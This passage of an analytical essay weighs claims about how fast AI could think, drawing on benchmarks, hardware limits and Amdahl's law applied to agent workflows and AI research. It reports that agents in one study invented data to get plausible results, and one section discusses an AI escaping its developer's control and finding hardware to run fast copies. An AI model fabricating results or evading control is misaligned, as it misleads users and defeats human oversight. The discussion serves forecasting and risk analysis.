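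Erdil prefers to compare total computation. He estimates that the human brain performs the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ operations per second and that a forward pass of a leading model takes $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ operations. By these estimates, a computer with the brain's capacity could run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Since real services were much slower, Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of the time thought faster than people.

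Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, or about $2.1 \times 10^{11}$ operations, so it would match the brain's estimated computation at

$$\frac{10^{15}}{2.1 \times 10^{11}} \approx 4{,}800 \text{ tokens per second}$$

At 50 tokens per second, the model does about 1% as much arithmetic as the brain. To match the brain's arithmetic rate, it would need about 4,800 tokens per second, which is within the theoretical range of 64 Rubin GPUs using speculative decoding.

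Estimates of the brain's computing speed are far too uncertain for this comparison to show much, though. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) cites a range of $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ operations per second, and *Artificial Stupidity* cites Bostrom's upper limit of about $10^{17}$. Kimi K3 would match the lowest of these figures at 5 tokens per second and the highest at 480,000. Even an exact figure would measure only the amount of computation, and two systems can solve the same problem with very different amounts.

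One reply to Erdil's post is that people care about how quickly a system can actually solve a problem, and that whenever AI has managed a task at all, it has done it far faster than humans. The second half of this is too strong. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could play as well as the top human players only if they had orders of magnitude more time to think. Deep Blue, which was about as strong as the world champion Garry Kasparov, needed a supercomputer to keep up. The size of the advantage also differs enormously between tasks. Erdil notes that computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times as fast as people, but puts their advantage over a fast typist at only about 20 times. (By the rule of three quarters of a word per token, it should be closer to 40.)

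Still, comparing how long people and models take on the same tasks seems better than comparing operations, because it requires no estimate of what the brain computes. It gives a separate ratio for each kind of task rather than one for all thinking, and the harder tasks matter most for claims about fast minds.

### How much thought fits into one pass

A model can do a lot of work before it writes anything. *Think Fast* (Gould et al., June 2026) tested how much, using over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. The models had to answer without written reasoning, so they had only the forward passes needed to read the question and write the answer.

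The study reports the results as time horizons, a measure that the evaluation group METR uses for software tasks and explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour is likely to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts an hour. The hour reflects how difficult the tasks are for people, and the model may need much more or much less time.

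For some questions, comparing a model's tokens per second with human speech greatly understates how fast the model thinks. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 has a 50% time horizon of more than 3 minutes, meaning that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people that long. The horizon for the best models has doubled about once a year. Suppose a person needs 3 minutes to answer a question. If the model reads the question in one second and writes a ten-token answer at 50 tokens per second, it finishes in 1.2 seconds, about 150 times as fast as the person. A person could speak about 600 tokens in 3 minutes, so a ratio based on speech would be only 15.

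That doesn't mean the model has done three minutes of human reasoning. A person may spend most of that time trying to remember a fact or doing sums on paper, while the model has the fact stored in its weights or does the sums in a few layers. The model also fails about half the questions at that level of difficulty.

The number of layers limits how long a chain of dependent steps can be within one pass. A step that depends on another's result has to happen in a later layer, so Kimi K3 can do at most 93 layer steps in a row before it has to write a token. Wider layers can do more in parallel but don't make the chain longer, so adding layers is the most direct way to fit more reasoning into a pass.

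Layers also pass on much more information than the written text does. Each layer of Kimi K3 passes 7,168 numbers to the next. Apart from the KV cache, one pass of the model gives the next only the chosen token, which can carry at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 160,000. Each layer can use only the part of the KV cache that the same layer computed earlier. To write out a step, the model therefore often has to compress a result into a few words and then work out what they imply.

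But adding layers makes each pass take longer. By Erdil's simple formula, a model with twice as many layers completes half as many passes per second, so the number of layer steps per second stays the same. The deeper model finishes sooner only if it reaches an answer in fewer than half as many tokens.

For long problems, most of a model's ability still comes from running many passes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models that can reason in writing and use tools, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 27-hour horizon is more than 500 times as long as the horizon without written reasoning, and horizons with written reasoning are growing more than three times as fast. The tasks and models differ, so these comparisons are rough. But the gap is large enough to show that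 models can't replace long chains of reasoning with a few very good passes, so serial speed still matters for hard problems.

### Time on whole tasks

According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than humans on software tasks that they complete successfully. This is partly because they write code faster and partly because they take fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and have to look up less.

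*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 human professionals with four agent systems on 16 tasks, such as analysing data or designing a web page. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. But their work was worse overall, and they sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result.

*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark by OpenAI, has larger tasks from many occupations. Experts reported that they needed 404 minutes on average for a subset of 220 tasks. GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, 90 times as fast. Other experts then compared the model's work with the human's. The last column of the table assumes that an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing the draft and redoes the whole task if the draft is no better than human work:

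| Model | Draft better than the human's | Time per draft | Speed-up, draft only | Speed-up with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1.2 min | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 2.2 min | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 2.5 min | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 4.5 min | 90× | 1.12× |

The better models were slower, as Erdil's objection predicts. GPT-5 took almost four times as long as GPT-4o but was more useful, since using GPT-4o this way would have lost time. If experts review each GPT-5 draft and keep asking for new ones until one is good enough, the speed-up rises to 1.39.

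These last figures are probably too pessimistic. Experts most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts as acceptable but weaker than the human version, so many wouldn't need a complete redo. The calculation also leaves out the time someone would spend reviewing human work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that even if every draft passed, the review alone would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and a newer model would need fewer redos. But the figure of 90 compares a first draft with a finished piece of work, so it shouldn't count as a measure of how much faster the model does the job.

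Comparisons based only on successful runs leave out the time spent on failed ones. In *BIABench* (2026), agents using GPT-5.6 Sol analysed microscope images. The median run took 10 minutes when the result was good and 21 minutes when it was very poor. If half of all runs failed and someone restarted each failed one, a good result would take about 31 minutes on average, three times as long as the successful run alone. Within a task, longer runs scored no higher than shorter ones.

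For some tasks, agents have been slower than people. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) timed agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent took 12 minutes to change two paragraphs to double spacing, which should take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds. The best of the 16 agents they examined took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. In the two systems they profiled, calls to large models took up most of the time. Much of that time went into prefill, because before each new step the agents sent the model the history of all earlier steps, including screenshots.

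Those agents used models from 2025, but people are hard to beat at this kind of work because they take so little time per step. In *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer set of such tasks, people averaged 67.5 steps and 201 seconds per task, or about 3 seconds per step. A model at 50 tokens per second can write 150 tokens in that time. An agent that takes the same steps but writes more than 150 tokens of reasoning before each one will be slower than a person, even if it reads the screen instantly. At 750 tokens per second, the limit rises to 2,250 tokens per step.

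The time a person takes to finish a task can also include time when nobody is working on it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that practitioners consider an agent that takes five minutes still more than ten times as fast as assigning the task to a colleague, especially when the team is short of staff. Much of that advantage may come from the colleague having other work to do first. Voice assistants, by contrast, are measured against the speed of human conversation, and practitioners who build them named latency as their biggest challenge.

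## The claims of thousandfold and millionfold thinking speed, tested against the limits

On whole tasks, AI's measured speed advantage over people mostly ranges from none to a factor of 90. Claims about future AI range from about that factor to a million. They rest on two different arguments. One starts from the fact that transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and the other from the fact that companies could run language models much faster than they now choose to.

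### From five times to a million

The speed superintelligence in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is faster than a human mind by several orders of magnitude. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the main examples. The simplest is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, reading a book would take it seconds, and a whole PhD thesis would take an afternoon. At a million times, it would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. To the slower of these two minds, a dropped teacup would seem to fall for several hours. (From table height it takes about 0.4 seconds, so it would really be a little over an hour.)

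Bostrom argues that at least a millionfold speedup is physically possible, because transistors switch more than a million times as fast as neurons fire and light travels more than a million times as fast as nerve signals. On Edge, an online magazine, he wrote that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) infers thinking speed directly from component speed. It says microprocessors are a million to a billion times faster than neurons, so "all else being equal" AIs could think a million times faster than people, a figure it calls conservative.

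Yudkowsky and Soares arrive at a smaller number. They explain it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors switch billions of times per second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose the work of one spike takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another:

$$\frac{10^9 \text{ operations per second}}{10^3 \text{ operations per spike} \times 10^2 \text{ spikes per second}} = 10^4$$

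They present this as a claim about what is physically possible, not an estimate of what simulating a neuron requires. But they also make the stronger claim that hardware from 2025 would be enough.

In 2023, Steinhardt predicted that the language models of 2030 would write at 5 times human thinking speed, with the middle half of the probability between 0.5 and 20 times. The human rate is 380 words per minute, the estimate for inner speech in fragments, which makes the predicted speed about 42 tokens per second. Under the $k^2$ rule, an owner who accepted a fifth of the total output could run the model at 125 times human speed, or about 1,050 tokens per second. The best models already run at 45 to 70 tokens per second, and Xiaomi's trial service passed 1,000 in June 2026, so on speed alone the forecast came true about four years early. Steinhardt warned against imagining a "sped-up human",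 since such a model would fail at some things people find easy.

The essayist Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that the technology of 2025 was nowhere near the limit. Gwern starts from a demonstration in which Llama 70B ran on Cerebras hardware at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a task in 1.5 seconds, and wouldn't be surprised if a combination of improvements cut that time to 10 milliseconds. Ordinary GPUs certainly have room to run faster, since Chen's H100 used only 27% of its memory bandwidth with a single stream.

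### What happens in a clock cycle

A GPU's clock ticks more than a billion times per second. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil argues that clock speed is a poor guide to thinking speed because nothing useful finishes within one tick. On an A100, accessing the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and accessing the next takes 200 to 350. Any matrix multiplication, however small, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks, and a multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers must do at least 200 multiplications in sequence for each token, so Erdil gets 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

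That last figure is a limit on *efficient* service. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows 1,100 tokens per second. Megakernels have since removed part of the 4.5 microseconds. The rest of the argument holds up well. Even Gemma 4 31B on Groq's chips takes 290 microseconds per token, which is 290,000 ticks of a one-gigahertz clock. Dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate gives ten million, but the fastest language models write about a thousand times as fast as people talk.

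Erdil doesn't deny that AIs can outpace people. In the discussion of the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also called the clock-speed calculation wrong, but expected AIs that eventually think and act at least 10 to 100 times as fast as humans. In Byrnes's example, an AI founding a company would look up corporate tax law, write a job advertisement and revise a prototype, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a good human founder. Erdil would probably agree if the AI can use any amount of computation, but expects such gains to come from throughput and better software, not from shorter delays.

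### Neurons, wires and heat

Critics of the 10,000-fold argument have also objected that a spike may involve far more computation than a thousand transistor operations. Max Harms, another AI safety researcher, answered that most of this computation could happen in parallel. More computation per neuron would then require more transistors but not more time, and only a long chain of dependent steps would slow the machine. Harms was more concerned that the argument leaves out the time needed to move information. But signals also travel faster in wires, at more than half the speed of light, compared with about 100 metres per second in nerves.

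This is a good answer for a machine in which every connection between neurons has its own circuit. On the hardware of 2025, the connections would sit in memory, and the chips would have to read them. How long that takes is easy to estimate. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell, puts the data needed to simulate one cycle of a brain-sized network at about $10^{15}$ bits, or 125 terabytes. Suppose the owner buys just enough chips to hold this, and the chips read all of it once per step. The last column compares the result with a neuron that fires 100 times per second:

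| Chip | Chips needed | Time to read everything once | Speed relative to the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,560 | 24 ms | 0.4× |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 430 | 15 ms | 0.7× |
| Groq 3 | 250,000 | 3.3 μs | 3,000× |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 2,800 | 2.1 μs | 4,800× |

On GPUs, a brain-sized network would run slower than the brain. On wafers, it could come within a factor of about two of Yudkowsky and Soares's figure, but only if thousands of wafers could exchange data instantly, which they couldn't. Using more chips than necessary would further cut the time spent reading from memory. The network may also have much less to read, because most neurons are silent most of the time and a clever design could skip their connections.

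Another reply to Erdil's post compares power densities. A modern processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01. Unlike the brain, chips already run close to their physical limits, so if the brain's computations ran in silicon, they could run at much higher power and therefore much faster.

Cannell starts from similar facts but concludes that the brain is slow because speed takes energy. A circuit equivalent to the brain would need about 10 watts at the brain's top rate of a thousand cycles per second. Power grows in proportion to speed, so a thousandfold speedup needs 10 kilowatts and a millionfold one needs 10 megawatts, which would make an object the size of a brain hotter than the surface of the sun. A system with separate memory needs much more power. Moving $10^{15}$ bits over the three centimetres between a GPU and its memory takes about 3,000 joules,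 or 300 kilowatts at a hundred steps per second. At 10,000 times that speed, the data movement alone would take 3 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors.

Cannell's numbers depend on the claim that the brain is already close to the physical limit of energy efficiency. Yudkowsky has put it about a million times short, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that Cannell's analysis is flawed. But the dispute is more about how much power fast minds would use than about whether they are possible. Many data centres use more than 10 megawatts. At 100 watts per square centimetre, as in a modern processor, 10 megawatts needs 10 square metres of chip. Divided into sheets stacked a centimetre apart, that chip would fill a cube less than half a metre wide, which light crosses in 1.5 nanoseconds. The brain's fastest signals need about a millisecond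 to cross 10 centimetres, or 650,000 times as long. The cube would produce as much heat per litre as the core of a nuclear reactor, and nobody knows how to build it, but neither heat nor the speed of light clearly rules it out.

### The time each layer would have

None of these authors works out what their multiples would require of a language model. Take human speech, at 3.3 tokens per second, as the human rate, and a model with 100 layers that writes one token per pass:

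| Multiple of speech | Tokens per second | Time per token | Time per layer | Distance light travels per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 330 | 3 ms | 30 μs | 9 km |
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 0.3 ms | 3 μs | 900 m |
| 10,000 | 33,000 | 30 μs | 0.3 μs | 90 m |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 million | 0.3 μs | 3 ns | 0.9 m |

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, which is already for sale, generates up to 750 tokens per second, more than 200 times as fast as people talk.

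Gemma 4 31B reaches about a thousandfold speed, at 3,431 tokens per second, though probably with more than one token per pass. A thousandfold is also almost exactly the ceiling for Kimi K3 on 64 Rubin GPUs, so a model of that size is unlikely to reach it without drafting or better hardware. Davies and colleagues warn that exchanges between chips have to take around one microsecond or fast memory is wasted. Even at one microsecond each, three exchanges per layer use up the whole 3 microseconds available for that layer.

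At a 10,000-fold speedup, each layer has 0.3 microseconds. About 90 Rubin GPUs could together read Kimi K3's 52 gigabytes of weights fast enough, in 30 microseconds, but the exchanges of data between chips would take too long. A layer needs at least two exchanges, and a single one takes at least 1.4 microseconds on NVIDIA's GB200. On Groq's first chips, one hop between neighbours would use the whole 0.3 microseconds. But light covers 90 metres in that time, and all the chips could easily sit within a few metres of each other, so the delay is a limit of present engineering.

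A millionfold speedup leaves 3 nanoseconds per layer. Two parts that have to exchange a message and a reply in that time can't be more than 45 centimetres apart. Even without any exchange between chips, there is hardly time to calculate. Three nanoseconds is nine ticks of a three-gigahertz clock, and a standard layer has four matrix multiplications in a row, each of which adds up thousands of products. One of Kimi K3's vectors has 7,168 numbers, and adding that many in pairs takes 13 rounds. Four matrix multiplications therefore need about 50 successive additions, not counting the multiplying itself. No digital chip of the current kind can do that in nine ticks.

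The table also helps test a claim that gives no speed multiple. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that an AI could work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes. Running copies in parallel doesn't help, because the lifetimes have to be consecutive. A working life of 40 years at 2,000 hours per year comes to about nine years of nonstop thought. A thousand such lives would take 91 years at 100 times human speed, nine years at 1,000 times and eleven months at 10,000 times. So an AI would have to think at close to 10,000 times human speed for the claim to matter much within a decade.

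### Ways around the limits

The table assumes one token per pass, 100 layers and familiar hardware, and a developer could change any of these.

Drafting and a shallower model together could make thousandfold speeds possible. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has 36 layers, and a pass through it on 128 chips would take about 0.2 milliseconds by the LIMINAL equation. If each pass yielded six tokens, as the best drafters manage in code and maths, the model would write 30,000 tokens per second, or 9,000 times the speed of speech. A few thousand times is more realistic, because drafting also takes time and real systems reach perhaps half the speed the equation gives. But this is a small model by current standards, and drafts tend to miss the hard steps in a chain of reasoning. To reach a million times the speed of speech with the same two changes, the model would have 50 nanoseconds per layer, which is as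 long as one hop between neighbouring chips takes in the Anton supercomputer.

Some of Gwern's ten routes to a speedup shorten the text a model has to write. They include a programming language designed for models, a vocabulary so large that a whole program takes a handful of tokens, terser reasoning, and reasoning in vectors that developers then train into the model. At 1,500 tokens per second, the demonstration task took at most 2,250 tokens. Even at 3,300 tokens per second, a model could write only 33 tokens in 10 milliseconds, so most of the 150-fold gain would have to come from writing less.

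Gwern also imagines a model "halved repeatedly a dozen times", with ten copies racing each other and another picking the winner. Halving Llama 70B that many times would leave about 17 million weights. The essay doesn't test how much ability the model would keep. It does show that a model can finish sooner without generating more tokens per second, since one that needs a hundredth as many tokens takes a hundredth of the time at the same rate.

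New hardware could avoid reading weights from memory and remove much of the data exchange between chips. An engineer who works on inference chips suggested in the discussion of Erdil's post that a separate multiplier for every weight would make a model about a million times faster than the brain. For a model with 175 billion weights, this would take 310,000 times the silicon of an H100. That figure seems far too pessimistic, because a circuit for one fixed 4-bit weight is much smaller than a general 16-bit multiplier, and the estimate for hard-wiring gpt-oss-120B was about 220 large chips. Erdil objected that a brain-sized version would cover about two square kilometres, so the speed of light would limit it to roughly 300,000 steps per second. The engineer replied that such a machine would consist of many separately clocked modules with optical links. This keeps all the modules busy but,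 as Erdil pointed out, does not shorten the delay for a single token. Gwern also suggests chips that run at 100 gigahertz in a pool of coolant, which would turn those nine ticks into 300.

Designs other than the transformer, the layered network behind today's language models, might need fewer dependent steps for the same thought, as the brain evidently does. Bostrom notes that whatever the brain does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred consecutive steps. Kimi K3, at its listed 33 tokens per second, gets through about 3,000 layers in a second. It already runs consecutive steps about 30 times as fast as a brain, but it apparently needs many more of them. A machine that worked like a brain would have a microsecond per step at 10,000 times human speed and 10 nanoseconds at a million times, about three times as long as the transformer has per layer at the same speedup.

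Bostrom had brain emulation in mind. His examples and the 10,000-fold argument are consistent with these calculations as claims about possible minds, and so is a millionfold speedup, though only on very exotic hardware. These claims don't carry over to language models. The inference from processor speed to thinking speed in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* depends on all else being equal, which isn't the case for a transformer spread over many chips.

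### One fast copy or thousands of slow ones

Speed is often part of the argument that AI could overpower humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares's version doesn't depend on a factor of 10,000, because *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a strong advantage in one or two respects may be decisive, as it was for the Spanish conquistadors. A mind that thought 100 times as fast as a person would do a year of thinking in less than four days. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes a "bare baseline" for superintelligence as many AIs that are each better than the top human experts and run at this speed.

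How many there can be depends on the hardware, and fast copies use it badly. Suppose an AI like Kimi K3 controls 64 Rubin GPUs, and every copy of it has a context of 100,000 tokens, with a cache of 2.7 gigabytes. After the weights, there is memory for about 6,300 copies. Reading all of it takes 15 milliseconds, so each copy could write up to 67 tokens per second. The alternatives, under equally ideal conditions, are:

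| Copies | Tokens per second, each | Multiple of speech | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,300 | 67 | 20 | 420,000 |
| 32 | about 1,200 | 360 | 38,000 |
| 1 | 3,300 | 1,000 | 3,300 |

One copy at full speed takes the place of 6,300 slow ones, and total output falls by a factor of almost 130.

Steinhardt's forecast understates this effect. He predicts 1.8 million copies in 2030, each working at 5 times human speed, and says the same hardware could instead run 360,000 agents at 125 times human speed, each doing a year of work in three days. But under the $k^2$ rule, a copy that runs 25 times as fast takes the place of 125 slower ones. That leaves 14,400 copies, which would do 14,400 years of work in three days.

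Fast copies are still worth running for some problems. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet, where someone running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching together would be only a bit quicker than one. The guide concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well. This holds if both do the same total amount of thinking. If the fast mind does less than a hundredth as much thinking as the group on the same chips, an AI with limited hardware would do better to keep a few fast copies for long chains of reasoning and run everything else slowly.

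An AI that escaped its developer's control would also have to find suitable machines. The engineer in the clock-speed discussion overstates this problem in expecting escaped models to run so slowly that they are "effectively dead", because their opponents would own the fast chips. Xiaomi ran a trillion-weight model at 1,000 tokens per second, 300 times the speed of speech, on a single server with eight ordinary GPUs. If the chips had to communicate over an ordinary network, at 143 microseconds per exchange, Kimi K3's 186 exchanges per token would limit it to 38 tokens per second, which is still 11 times as fast as speech. Another participant objected that the defenders' AIs would have to be trustworthy and capable enough to help, and that an escaped AI might redesign its software to suit older chips.

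Running a very large model at a thousand times the speed of speech or more takes a whole rack of tightly linked GPUs, or wafers and SRAM chips that few companies have, and the rightful owner would lose nearly all the output of that hardware. The engineer therefore suggests keeping track of who makes and buys such chips. In a direct contest between AIs, a small difference in speed could matter more than being many times faster than humans. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a trader who is faster by a nanosecond may win most of the trades.

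## What faster token generation does not speed up

An AI agent fixing a bug writes code, runs the tests, waits, reads the result and writes more code. A faster model shortens the writing but not the wait for the tests. If generating tokens takes up a fraction $p$ of a task's time and becomes $s$ times as fast, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers first used to work out how much a program gains from additional processors. Suppose generation takes 70% of a task's time and becomes 15 times as fast, going from 50 to 750 tokens per second. The task then finishes 2.9 times as fast. With an infinitely fast model, it would finish 3.3 times as fast. The whole task can become 100 times as fast only if everything else took at most 1% of the original time.

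*Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes how OpenAI ran into this limit in early 2026. Its main models had been running at about 65 tokens per second, and GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model on Cerebras hardware, ran at about 1,000. OpenAI's servers reprocessed the whole conversation for every action an agent took. Slow generation had hidden this overhead, but with the faster model, users were waiting for ordinary processors before they could use the fast ones. A first round of fixes cut the time to the first token by almost 45%, which wasn't enough. OpenAI then kept one connection open for the whole task, and early customers reported improvements of up to 40%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026), the model also doesn't run tests unless the user asks, which avoids a slow step but removes a check on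 the work.

### Where agents' time goes

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on everyday use, covering 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. Requests took 4.3 minutes on average, with 41% of that time spent on generation and 60% on tools (the two overlap slightly). But the median request took 38 seconds, and the median tool time was 0.3 seconds. Calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls and 85% of tool time. A faster model would therefore make most requests feel much quicker but save a smaller share of the total hours. The developers used the agents for research, so some of the slow calls were probably experiments.

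On benchmarks, the model's share of the time depends mostly on what the tools do. In short coding exercises, where the finished program runs almost instantly, *JS$^2$* (2026) measured a share of 99.9%. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on five benchmarks with two open models of about 30 billion weights, and the model took 71 to 98% of the time. Tools took the most time on questions that require web research. Web pages also take an unpredictable amount of time. In one *SPORK* (2026) workload, half of the tool calls took less than 1.2 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. Searching a local document collection took 62% of the time in the question-answering tasks of *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026).

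Token generation takes a smaller share of the time in scientific work. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents find and run specialist models, for example to classify stretches of human DNA. Running code took 54 to 73% of the time. The share was highest with Claude Sonnet 5, whose results also depended most on how much time it had.

The share of time spent on tools also depends on the set-up. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, tools took 40% of the time in *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) but at most 18% in tests by Yuan and colleagues, although both used open models of similar size. In the 144 software tasks measured in *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), starting the agent and its isolated environment took 31 to 48% of the time. Keeping environments ready in advance would avoid most of that.

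The table applies Amdahl's law to these measurements:

| Study | Model's share of time | Speed-up with a 15 times faster model | Speed-up with an infinitely fast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, five benchmarks | 71–98% | 3.0–11.7 | 3.4–50 |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 65% | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Yu and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 60% | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Zheng and colleagues, software tasks | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 | 1.7–1.8 |
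| Zhu and colleagues, everyday requests | 41% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Wiedmann and colleagues, scientific tasks | 27–46% | 1.3–1.8 | 1.4–1.9 |

These speed-ups are somewhat too high because the model's share includes time when it isn't writing. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues estimate a delay of 3.1 seconds before the first token of each step, which covers network delay, queues and reading the new part of the prompt. The median step has 184 tokens, which take 3.0 seconds to write at the median speed of 61 tokens per second. Making the writing 15 times faster would therefore make such a step less than twice as fast. Yuan and colleagues found that decode took at least 91% of the model's time, but they used their own server and limited the number of agents on it. *JS$^2$* reports that queueing replaces decode as the main delay when many agents share a server. Fast services could make queueing worse, since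 they run fewer streams on the same hardware.

A faster model also leaves the rest of the task taking a larger share of the total time. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), moving one tool-using system to a better GPU reduced the model's share from about 88% to 77%. If everything else took as long as before, the model became 2.2 times as fast and the whole task 1.9 times as fast.

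Faster token generation also doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for the user. In Zhu and colleagues' data, this was 92% of session time, though that includes sessions left open for days. If each pause is capped at an hour, waiting falls to 64% and the model's share is 14.5%, so even an infinitely fast model would get through these sessions only 1.17 times as fast. This limit doesn't apply to agents that work without supervision.

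### Experiments, training runs and machines

Research involves much longer waits than running a test suite. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) discusses two in AI research: training a model from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often requires a lot of computation. Neither gets much shorter when a single stream runs faster, because both depend mainly on how much arithmetic many chips can do in total. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, since the model has to write out long attempts during training. Outside computing, cells grow at their own rate, drug trials have to follow patients for months or years, and a faster controller can't make a robot arm move a million times faster.

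In an online discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, called Steinhardt's $k^2$ rule a very big deal if true, because AIs could then think more than a hundred times as fast as people on the tasks most limited by serial thought. Another participant replied that the slowest step always limits the overall speed. Better AI needs algorithms, computing power, data and robots, the participant argued, and designing an engine, for example, would become 50 times faster, not a million times.

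Kokotajlo replied that Amdahl's law was nothing new and that an "intelligence explosion" only requires AI research to go at least ten times as fast as now. Kokotajlo expected research to go faster than that, even when limited by its slowest component. The two largely agreed about the physical world. Kokotajlo expected possibly several years between the arrival of superintelligence and robots covering the earth, with industry at first growing perhaps twice as fast as China's. The other participant put that rate at 30% per year, at which industry would take more than two years to double.

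By Amdahl's law, making thinking 125 times as fast makes research as a whole ten times as fast only if thinking now takes up at least 91% of the time. That share seems too high for a field that spends months on training runs. Kokotajlo's tenfold estimate therefore holds only if fast thinkers also reduce the time spent waiting.

### How much of the waiting can go away

Faster models could probably also greatly reduce the time spent on steps other than token generation. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed list of steps, but a researcher who has the equivalent of a month to plan each experiment may need far fewer experiments. Some experiments could run as simulations, and slow tools could get faster. If generation takes 70% of the time and becomes 15 times faster, and better planning also cuts the remaining time to a third, the overall speed-up rises from 2.9 times to 6.8 times.

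AI already helps to remove such delays. An engineer got the first prototype of the fix for OpenAI's connection problem by running a Codex agent overnight. In Yu and colleagues' system, a small model predicts the agent's next tool calls and runs them early in a separate copy of the files. The system uses a result only if the agent then makes the same call and nothing that call depends on has changed. This made tasks about 1.3 times as fast on three benchmarks, and the share of tasks solved did not fall where the researchers measured it. But the system needed almost twice as much GPU time. It would probably save less time with a very fast model, because it mostly runs tools while the model is writing.

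Economists have a formula for bottlenecks that are only partial:

$$S = \left(p\,s^{\rho} + 1 - p\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The number $\rho$ describes how well more thinking can replace the other inputs, such as experiments. At $\rho = -1$ the formula is exactly Amdahl's law, and the closer a negative $\rho$ is to zero, the weaker the bottleneck. With $p$ at 70%:

| $\rho$ | 15 times faster thinking | 125 times faster | Infinitely fast |
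|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| −0.5 | 4.3 | 7.6 | 11 |
| −0.2 | 5.7 | 17 | about 400 |

Kokotajlo's tenfold speed-up is therefore compatible with the bottleneck only if the bottleneck is weak. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. One critic replied that the starting point matters as much as $\rho$. In a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, who thinks ten times slower than normal, someone could use the same formula to argue that even billions of superintelligences would hardly speed up progress. That conclusion would be absurd, because hiring more people would help enormously. The benefit of faster thinking depends on whether AI research is currently short of thinking or of computing power.

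A strict bottleneck would limit how much code companies write. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers the case where research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. If coding takes half the time, even infinitely fast coding can only double the output of code. A much larger increase would mean that people are using faster coding to do things they would otherwise have skipped, such as testing more product ideas, not that research has sped up by the same amount.

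In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that fully automating AI research has about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of progress in under one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten. Even with many AI researchers working in parallel, these speedups are far smaller than the thousandfold and millionfold increases claimed for thinking speed.

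### What more copies can't replace

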